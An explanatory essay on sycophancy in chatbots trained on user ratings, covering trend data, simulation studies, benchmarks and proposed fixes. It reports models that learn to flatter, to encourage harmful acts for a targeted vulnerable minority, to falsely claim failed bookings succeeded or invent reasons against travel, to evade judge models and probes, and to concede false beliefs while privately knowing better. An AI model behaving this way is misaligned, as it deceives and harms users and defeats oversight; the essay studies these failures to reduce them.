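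Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The first few models were somewhat less one-sided than later ones, but since 2024 one-sidedness has risen only slightly, and the rise is not statistically significant (p = 0.136). At that pace, models would take about ten years to become as one-sided as a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic.

This is good evidence against a fast, general rise, but not against a slow one. We would expect slow drift in a modest sample to produce a small upward trend that falls short of significance, but chance can also produce one. Combining results from eight companies could also hide a rise in one company's models if another's fell.

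Conlon and Schwardmann give one reason why drift might level off. Their 1,500 participants found the deliberately sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable than the ordinary one. If chatbots are already about as agreeable as most people want, honest ratings may stop making them more so.

According to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an online fact-check, Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1. This doesn't contradict the rise in the feedback data, because Anthropic's test compares models on the same set of cases, while the feedback data also reflect what users bring to the conversation.

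*Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini agreed with users' opinions much less often than ChatGPT-3.5 and other older models had in an earlier study. The newer models took a neutral position more often. That may be appropriate on a philosophical question, but a model that never takes a position would also score well on such a test.

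A lower sycophancy score can also mean that a model has become more resistant to correction. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models that gave in to users less often also tended to be less likely to revise their answers when they received good information. Among models with publicly available weights, the correlation was 0.90. A developer tracking sycophancy therefore also needs to test whether the model still revises its answers when it should.

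A single sycophancy test will not cover every form of the problem. *PARROT* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark with separate tests for taking the user's side, mirroring the user's views, accepting delusions, and judging a claim differently depending on who made it. Models' scores on these tests correlated only weakly, at less than 0.3. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that two forms arise at different stages of training. Models already deferred to claims in a prompt before any training as assistants. Dropping a correct answer because the user objected was largely absent at that stage but appeared in every model after further training. One form could therefore increase while the other stayed the same.

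Users sometimes try to track these changes from memory. Noshin and colleagues found people on Reddit comparing ChatGPT's releases this way. One wrote that the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and that versions after May had become overly agreeable. If this person meant April 2025, that was the month of HH. Memory is a poor baseline for slow changes, especially when people have grown used to the newer behaviour.

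### Harm that comes after the rating

Even a perfect record of a chatbot's answers wouldn't show how those answers affected people later. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem after withdrawing HH, writing that it hadn't fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply might be kind, plausible and within the rules. But if the chatbot keeps endorsing the same interpretation and learns which reassurances the person accepts, the person may find other explanations harder to consider. A reviewer who reads only one reply would see nothing wrong. The example is hypothetical, and Li, Jiang and Liu don't claim that chatbots usually have this effect.

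The cause of a gradual change in a user would be hard to establish even if researchers followed them for months. If a user becomes more isolated while talking to a chatbot, the chatbot may have contributed, the user may have turned to it because they were isolated, or both may be true. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to observe users repeatedly and compare them with similar people who used the chatbot differently. A thumbs-up on the first day provides none of this evidence, and a week-long A/B test provides little.

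Flattering answers don't always distort decisions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. But participants who talked to it ended up further from their initial leaning, on average, than those who made the same decisions without it. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot raised enough points people had overlooked to outweigh its bias. A more sycophantic version largely removed this benefit, but still didn't push people further toward their initial leaning. Most of the tasks were economic decisions, so the results may not apply to a lonely person asking about a friend. They still show that a developer can't work out the harm from a sycophancy score alone.

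### When only some users are affected

An average can also hide a large change for a few people. Willison quotes an Anthropic study of people seeking personal guidance from Claude, which found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, both exceptions to the general pattern. Suppose relationships make up 5% of a chatbot's conversations and the rate there rises from 25% to 35%. The overall rate rises by only half a percentage point, which is too small to notice, as in the earlier example. The developer could find the increase by testing each subject separately, but only if it has chosen the right subjects and has enough prompts for each. If it tests many small groups, some will seem to get worse by chance.

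Williams and colleagues showed in 2024 how training on users' ratings could produce this kind of concentrated harm. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small, safety-trained open model, and had it talk to users simulated by another language model, which also scored each conversation from 1 to 10. They treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on them with KTO, and repeated the cycle with the new version.

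Besides the ticket-booking task, they simulated three kinds of conversation. In one, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as drink, gamble or steal, and gave high ratings if it encouraged them. In another, users were unsure about trying something risky, and were more satisfied later if they went ahead. In the third, users asked political questions that revealed their own views.

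At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, and the chatbot learned it within a few rounds of training. It encouraged the therapy users, left out the drawbacks of risky choices, and strongly agreed even with extreme political opinions. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit considered selling medicine from her workplace. The chatbot called this a temporary loan and advised her on how to hide it. Harmful behaviour also increased in three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

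The researchers then made the therapy simulation more realistic by having most users reward good advice. They gave each user a short profile that the chatbot could read. Some profiles described a person who was gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and only these users rewarded it for encouraging their harmful wishes. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while behaving properly with almost everyone else.

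The chatbot could earn high ratings from both the 2% minority and the other 98% of users by answering them differently. Users whose profiles suggested dependence usually approved of bad advice, and the other 98% never rated those conversations. If everyone had rated the same answer, the majority would easily have outvoted the minority.

The chatbot could single out users who rewarded bad advice even without an obvious label such as "gullible". In one version, half the users rewarded bad advice, and their profiles differed from the others only in listing red rather than blue as their favourite colour. The chatbot learned to treat red as a sign that a user would reward bad advice. In another version, both groups began with identical messages and had no distinguishing profiles, so the chatbot had to pick up differences during the conversation. It did so imperfectly, behaving harmfully in 75%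 of conversations with users who rewarded it and 20% of those with users who didn't.

### What the standard tests missed

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models through two standard sycophancy tests and one toxicity test. One sycophancy test contained 1,070 quiz questions, and the user sometimes suggested an answer. In the other, the user asked for feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions that they claimed to like, dislike or have written. Training often had little effect on the scores, even when all the simulated users had rewarded harmful behaviour. The therapy chatbot scored about the same as the original model when only 2% of users had rewarded such behaviour.

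This makes sense, because none of the test prompts came from a dependent user seeking permission to gamble. Even a test that included such users in their true proportion could miss the problem. If a chatbot started misbehaving with every member of a 2% group, the overall rate of bad answers would rise by at most 2 percentage points, or about 1.1 standard errors in the 1,000-prompt example. A test made up entirely of such users would reveal the problem, but the developer would need to know which users to include, and few would think to test a group such as people whose favourite colour is red.

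Another language model reading conversations like those used in training could spot the harmful answers, at least when the behaviour was blatant, but it was much less reliable when the chatbot merely nudged users toward a bad choice. The chatbot's written reasoning wasn't a dependable warning either, because when the chatbot could reason in a hidden scratchpad, it nearly always justified encouraging harmful behaviour as being for the user's own good.

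### Safety training and filtering

To prevent the harm, Williams and colleagues first mixed examples from standard safety datasets into each round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour didn't fall by much. In the therapy simulation, the added examples nevertheless improved the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the chatbot had become safer.

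The researchers also had a judge model, GPT-4o mini, remove harmful conversations before training. In different versions, they gave it a general instruction, a list of written principles, or a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. Another version used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every setting.

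With filtering, the chatbot in the booking task stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, it tried to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The judge often let this through, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the booking error and that hiding it was deceptive. A customer would eventually discover a missing ticket, but might never realise that the chatbot had invented a reason not to travel.

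In the therapy and political simulations, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. If slightly encouraging answers consistently earn better ratings than cautious ones, training can make the model more encouraging than any of the examples it saw.

These experiments show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. A small language model played most of the users, the booking tool always failed, and the simulated ratings were the chatbot's only source of reward. The 2% figure isn't an estimate of how many real people would reward such advice. Williams and colleagues didn't run the training with real users because it would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

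### The sincere minority

The vulnerable users in these simulations rated honestly, but most other users didn't share their tastes. We can call them a sincere minority, as distinct from an adversarial minority or a sincere majority.

Williams and colleagues point out that these users' influence resembles a backdoor, because the chatbot behaves badly only in response to certain cues. Nobody planted this backdoor, though, and a filter for hostile users could easily miss it, since each person's ratings would be consistent and few other people would have rated the same kind of conversation.

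A chatbot has less opportunity to single people out in this way when its feedback comes from paid raters. It usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can learn what pleases raters in general but not what pleases one particularly dependent person. Ordinary users often tell the chatbot a great deal about themselves before they rate an answer.

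## What reduces flattery learned from honest users?

To reduce flattery learned from honest users, a developer can change who rates answers and when, how much the ratings count, what else earns reward, and which tests a model must pass before release. All of these changes require somebody to set a standard for good answers other than users' approval. Removing dishonest raters can't fix this kind of feedback, because there may not be any.

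Better ratings can remove only the flattery that ratings caused. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested saved copies of three open models from each stage of training. They measured whether a model gave up correct answers when challenged, adopted users' opinions, and protected users' self-image when giving advice. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, which came before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In SmolLM3, agreement with users' opinions rose from 71% to 92% during supervised fine-tuning and then stayed there.

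A developer may therefore also need to check the example answers its models imitate for flattery. But these were research models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the results don't show how much flattery a company adds when it trains on its own users' thumbs ratings, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

### Who rates, and when

If Shapira and colleagues are right that people reward agreement more when rating answers to their own questions, a developer could reduce flattery by having other people rate the answers. Comparing groups of raters gives limited evidence of whether this would work.

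In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, researchers at Meta studied three public collections of people's choices between chatbot answers. They had a language model score how much each answer agreed with a claim the user had made, then checked whether people had chosen the answer that agreed more.

| Dataset and raters | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (more minus less) |
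|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: crowdworkers in the role of the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena: visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment: annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Some of this preference was reasonable. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 14 points when a user made a correct factual claim, and agreeing was right in those cases. But they favoured it by 23 points when the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such invalid claims.

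These collections differ in their prompts, answers and instructions as well as their raters, so the comparison doesn't test Shapira and colleagues' conjecture. It does suggest that feedback about agreement can differ considerably depending on whom a developer asks and how. The Meta researchers recommend checking how often users are right in the training data and rebalancing it, since a model trained mostly on examples with correct users may learn to agree with users in general. This requires judging which users are right. In this study a language model did that, and its judgments matched those of most of the human checkers on 92% of 299 examples.

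Even a careful stranger rating a conversation can't know how its advice will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried collecting ratings after the outcome. In their main example, a shopping chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer could learn about them only by asking. A customer who rates the conversation immediately has to guess whether they will be happy with the purchase, and the chatbot can make that guess more favorable by exaggerating.

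Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, so the researchers simulated them. A language model played the customer, who chose a product, learned whether it had a required feature, such as an 8K screen, and then judged the conversation. The outcome depended on the product's real features, so the chatbot could gain nothing by making false claims about them.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with a chatbot trained on immediate ratings or one trained on ratings given after the simulated outcome. They measured the benefit to each customer on a scale where an unsuitable product scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and the cheapest suitable product scored 1.

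| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Customer's rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, so an A/B test that counted only immediate ratings would have barely distinguished the chatbot that helped its customers from the one that left them worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing.

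Shopping suits this method because anyone can look up whether a television has an 8K screen. Advice about a marriage can't be checked that way, and a simulated outcome would depend on what the simulator assumes about marriages. Delayed ratings from real users have a different weakness, since the Claude users who adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably. The benefit also carried over only slightly to flattery in general. Training on delayed judgments lowered the model's score on a separate sycophancy test, where lower is better, from 0.685 to 0.667.

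### Changing the reward

The simplest change to the reward is to give thumbs ratings less weight, as Meta did with its heart emojis. Suppose agreeing with a misconception scores 0.20 higher than correcting it on thumbs ratings, while correcting it scores 0.10 higher on a separate reward for accuracy. If the developer takes a weighted average, correction scores higher overall whenever thumbs ratings have less than a third of the weight. This works only because the second reward favours correction. If the second reward were based on return visits, and flattery increased those too, no choice of weights would help.

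Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted change, which subtracts a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a user's false belief:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − λA(x, y).

Here r is the original reward for answer y to prompt x. A is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty applies only to prompts that contain a false belief. To find the right size for λ, they require that training must not make the chatbot agree with false beliefs more often than it did at the start. Among all the ways of meeting this condition, they look for the one that changes the result of ordinary training the least. They prove that there is exactly one, with

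λ = max(0, ln(m₁/m₀) / β).

As before, β measures how strongly training favours reward, m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average among corrections. The penalty is zero if training wouldn't increase agreement without it.

In the earlier example with honest raters who slightly preferred agreement, a β of 5 gave m₁ = 2.73 and m₀ = 1. The penalty is ln(2.73)/5 ≈ 0.20, which cancels agreement's lead. The chatbot then agrees with the misconception 20% of the time, as it did before training, instead of 41%.

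When agreeing answers vary in quality, the right penalty also depends on the training strength β. In the example with nine mildly flattering answers and one absurd one, the penalty rises from about 0.30 at β = 1 to about 0.38 at β = 5, because stronger training favours the nine mild answers. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps the average rate from rising. They haven't tried either version in training.

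The correction only keeps the model from agreeing with false beliefs more often than it did after supervised fine-tuning. If that rate is already too high, as Yang and colleagues' results suggest it might be, the developer needs a larger penalty. In the two-answer example, reducing the rate from 20% to 5% would take a penalty of about 0.51 at β = 5.

Obtaining A is the larger difficulty, because the developer needs to detect agreement reliably during training and know which users are mistaken. Agreement can be hard to detect, for instance when an answer uses selective emphasis to leave a false belief uncorrected. Suppose half of the agreeing answers do this and the detector catches only the other, more open half. At β = 5, even a very large penalty would leave the chatbot agreeing about 25% of the time, more than at the start, and always in the form that the detector misses.

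Papadatos and Freedman had already tested a penalty of this general kind in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish sycophantic answers from others using a reward model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an answer. They subtracted the probe's score from the reward, scaling it so that the penalty typically varied three-quarters as much as the reward.

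The test used a chatbot's comments on 300 poems. The user said they liked the poem, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion. For each request, the chatbot wrote up to 32 comments, and the reward model picked the best. Choosing from more comments made the feedback depend more on what the user had said when the ordinary reward was used, but less when the penalty was added.

This test checks only whether the same poem gets equally positive comments whoever is asking, so nobody has to decide how good the poem is. But it covers a single kind of flattery, and the researchers selected among finished answers without retraining the chatbot. They also note that probes can be brittle, so a chatbot trained against one for long enough might learn to flatter in ways the probe doesn't detect.

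A language model can also serve as the detector. Conlon and Schwardmann had four research assistants rate flattery and agreement in a sample of the study's conversations. Claude Sonnet 4's ratings correlated with the assistants' ratings at least as well as the assistants' ratings correlated with each other. This is encouraging for measuring ordinary conversations, but judging answers from a model trained to evade the detector is harder.

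To train GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test messages, where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052, and the GPT-5 version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

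These are large reductions, and the measurements on real traffic make it less likely that GPT-5 had only learned to do well on the test messages. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so we can't tell how much the new reward contributed. The system card doesn't specify whether the method that scored answers in training also scored them in the tests. If it did, some of the measured improvement could be flattery that the method failed to detect.

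### How leaderboards adjust for style

Public leaderboards have to deal with distortions from both hostile and honest voters. On Chatbot Arena, someone who recognises an unnamed model by its style could vote for it every time, and the site can look for such people with the test for odd voters. Honest voters distort the rankings because they tend to like long answers with plenty of headings, lists and bold text.

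The site handles style by adding it to the Bradley-Terry model. In simplified form,

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ(s_A − s_B)),

where θ is a model's strength, s measures a feature of its answer such as length, and γ is how much voters like that feature. The site estimates these effects together and can then rank models by θ alone. This doesn't require anyone to accuse a voter of bad faith.

A leaderboard could in principle treat flattery the same way, but flattery is much harder to measure than length, because a program can count words without judging whether an answer is good. If the site adjusted for all agreement, it would penalise models for agreeing with users who were right. If it adjusted only for agreement with false claims, it would first have to identify those claims, and Shapira and colleagues' penalty has the same difficulty.

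### Written principles and automatic judges

A developer can also write down how its chatbot should behave and reward answers that comply. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. A language model has no feelings that an answer could hurt, and it can judge answers against such a document far more cheaply than people can.

However, the document's wording can bring the flattery back. The Meta researchers tested this with 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, which they chose as likely to make an automatic judge favour flattery. They had Claude Opus write grading instructions for each value without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

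The researchers trained copies of a small Llama model with these judges. For each value, one judge emphasised it and another emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copy whose judge emphasised the value agreed inappropriately more often in all 20 pairs. The average rate was 39.9% when the judge emphasised the value, 36.9% when it emphasised the opposite, and 37.9% when its instructions were neutral. Supportiveness produced the largest gap, at 6 percentage points. The average gap grew from 0.3 points after ten steps to 3 points after 1,000.

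The effect was modest even with values chosen to produce it, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Still, the models learned to agree with people who were wrong after training on an apparently kind instruction, with no human raters involved. A developer that replaces users' ratings with written principles therefore also needs to test whether those principles cause flattery.

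### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It would give more weight to hands-on testers' opinions, let some users opt into an "alpha" test before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

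The sycophancy results for GPT-5, published in August 2025, show that OpenAI had begun testing for flattery. It then extended its tests to related harms. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update that October, and reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an MIT lab found OpenAI's newer model significantly better in conversations that imitated mental health crises, although it still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

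OpenAI also publishes more about smaller updates than it did in April 2025. In August 2026, for example, it released safety results for an update to GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, including its first tests designed around teenagers.

There is less evidence about blocking launches. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 on its tests of mental health conversations and emotional reliance, but released it anyway. OpenAI had promised to consider such problems formally, not to reject every model with a slightly lower score, so the release didn't break its promise. But many small declines could add up to the gradual drift that comparisons with the previous version tend to miss.

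OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally. OpenAI presents this evaluation as part of its protection against harmful actions by the model, such as cyberattacks, so its description doesn't show whether a flattering model would fail. The public would also rarely hear about a blocked model, because it would never be released. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the sycophancy score at which it would hold back a release.

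### Flattery in 2026 models

Independent tests still find plenty of flattery in 2026 models, particularly in long conversations. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A language model played a user with a personal problem, such as someone anxious about a performance review who wants to manipulate test data. It sent five messages, adapting them to the chatbot's replies. An automatic judge decided whether the chatbot had given in without good reason, praised the user too much, or otherwise let the user's wishes distort its answer.

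The models failed between 26% (Grok 4.6) and 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the 390 scenarios designed to test flattery. About a third of the failures were severe. The most common fault was abandoning a well-supported position because the user insisted without offering new evidence. Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed nearly all of them.

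These percentages don't measure how often the models flatter ordinary users. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke flattery, wrote two versions of each, and kept the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, failed. If it failed both or neither, they chose at random. The results are more useful for comparing models or instructions, though this selection may put DeepSeek at a disadvantage.

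Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, tested models under much heavier pressure. Their simulated user held a false belief, never conceded, and made a new argument every turn for up to 25 turns. In half of the 200 conversations the user assumed something factually false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and in the other half the user assumed a stereotype was true. The table shows how often each commercial model ended up asserting the user's belief.

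| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The models did not state the correct position in their first answer to 2% to 8% of the factual questions, so a few of their failures on those questions were due to ignorance. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which might have affected its score. Few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, but someone with a delusion might well argue for longer.

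More knowledge wouldn't have prevented many of these failures. Tang and colleagues analysed cases in which a model gave in and its written reasoning was available to read. In 50% to 89% of these cases, the reasoning still contained the correct position. In one, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and planned a corrective note, but left the note out of its reply.

A chatbot's knowledge of the user also affects how much it flatters them. The Meta researchers gave 14 models a single message from a simulated user, with or without a one-paragraph profile of that user. The profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to information about the user.

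OpenAI promised users more personalisation in its response to the GPT-4o episode. Personalisation could reduce flattery if people choose a blunter personality, but could increase it if the chatbot keeps a detailed memory of them. The Meta researchers suggest leaving out user profiles when a task calls for factual correction. The profile also had less effect when a long conversation came between it and the question.

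### Colder answers and lost users

A chatbot can stop flattering people by becoming unpleasant, so Pulipaka and colleagues also tested whether models acknowledged the feelings and circumstances users had shared, described them accurately, and left personal decisions to users. They compared the models' ordinary behaviour with their behaviour when told to put accuracy first. For four of the models, they also tried instructions asking for both accuracy and proportionate warmth.

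| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash: flattery failures | Gemini 3.8 Flash: empathy failures | GPT-6 Astra: flattery failures | GPT-6 Astra: empathy failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

Instructions to put accuracy first greatly reduced flattery in all eight models, but empathy failures rose in all of them too. A developer that measured only flattery would have counted the change as a clear success. About half of the empathy failures under these instructions were severe, for example because the reply could have been written for anyone.

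Also asking for warmth avoided most of this drawback, though the models still flattered more than under the accuracy-first instructions. The researchers had adjusted the combined instructions by hand to do well on their own test, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere. They also advise against using their judge as a reward, because a model would learn to match how the judge applies the rules without necessarily improving.

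Training can have a similar side effect. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

Users may spend less time with a less flattering chatbot, and a company that measures success by return visits will see that as a loss. But a study by OpenAI and MIT, described by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, suggests that heavy use can be a bad sign. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may simply use ChatGPT more, but either way, a company would be wrong to treat their frequent visits as a sign of satisfaction.

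The safety researchers suggested encouraging people in very long sessions to take a break. According to three employees, some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI took up the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

Some users openly wanted the old behaviour. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and users protested so strongly that it restored the model for paying users within days. People protested again when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Yang and colleagues mention both this backlash from users who had come to depend on GPT-4o and lawsuits over alleged real-world harm linked to the model's sycophancy.

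If these users had organised to give every GPT-5 answer a thumbs-down, their ratings would have been both coordinated and sincere. A filter might have flagged them as an attack, since many accounts would suddenly have rated in the same way. But the users would have been expressing a real preference, and the developer would have learned something about what they had lost. The developer would still have had to decide whether to restore it, and analysing the ratings could not have settled that.

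At present the developers make that decision, mostly through documents such as the Model Spec. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour. If that means more ratings of individual answers, those ratings will probably favour agreement too. Asking people what rules a chatbot should follow might give a different result. Yang and colleagues point out that truthfulness is people's most common demand of AI, though many of them presumably also press thumbs-up when a chatbot takes their side.
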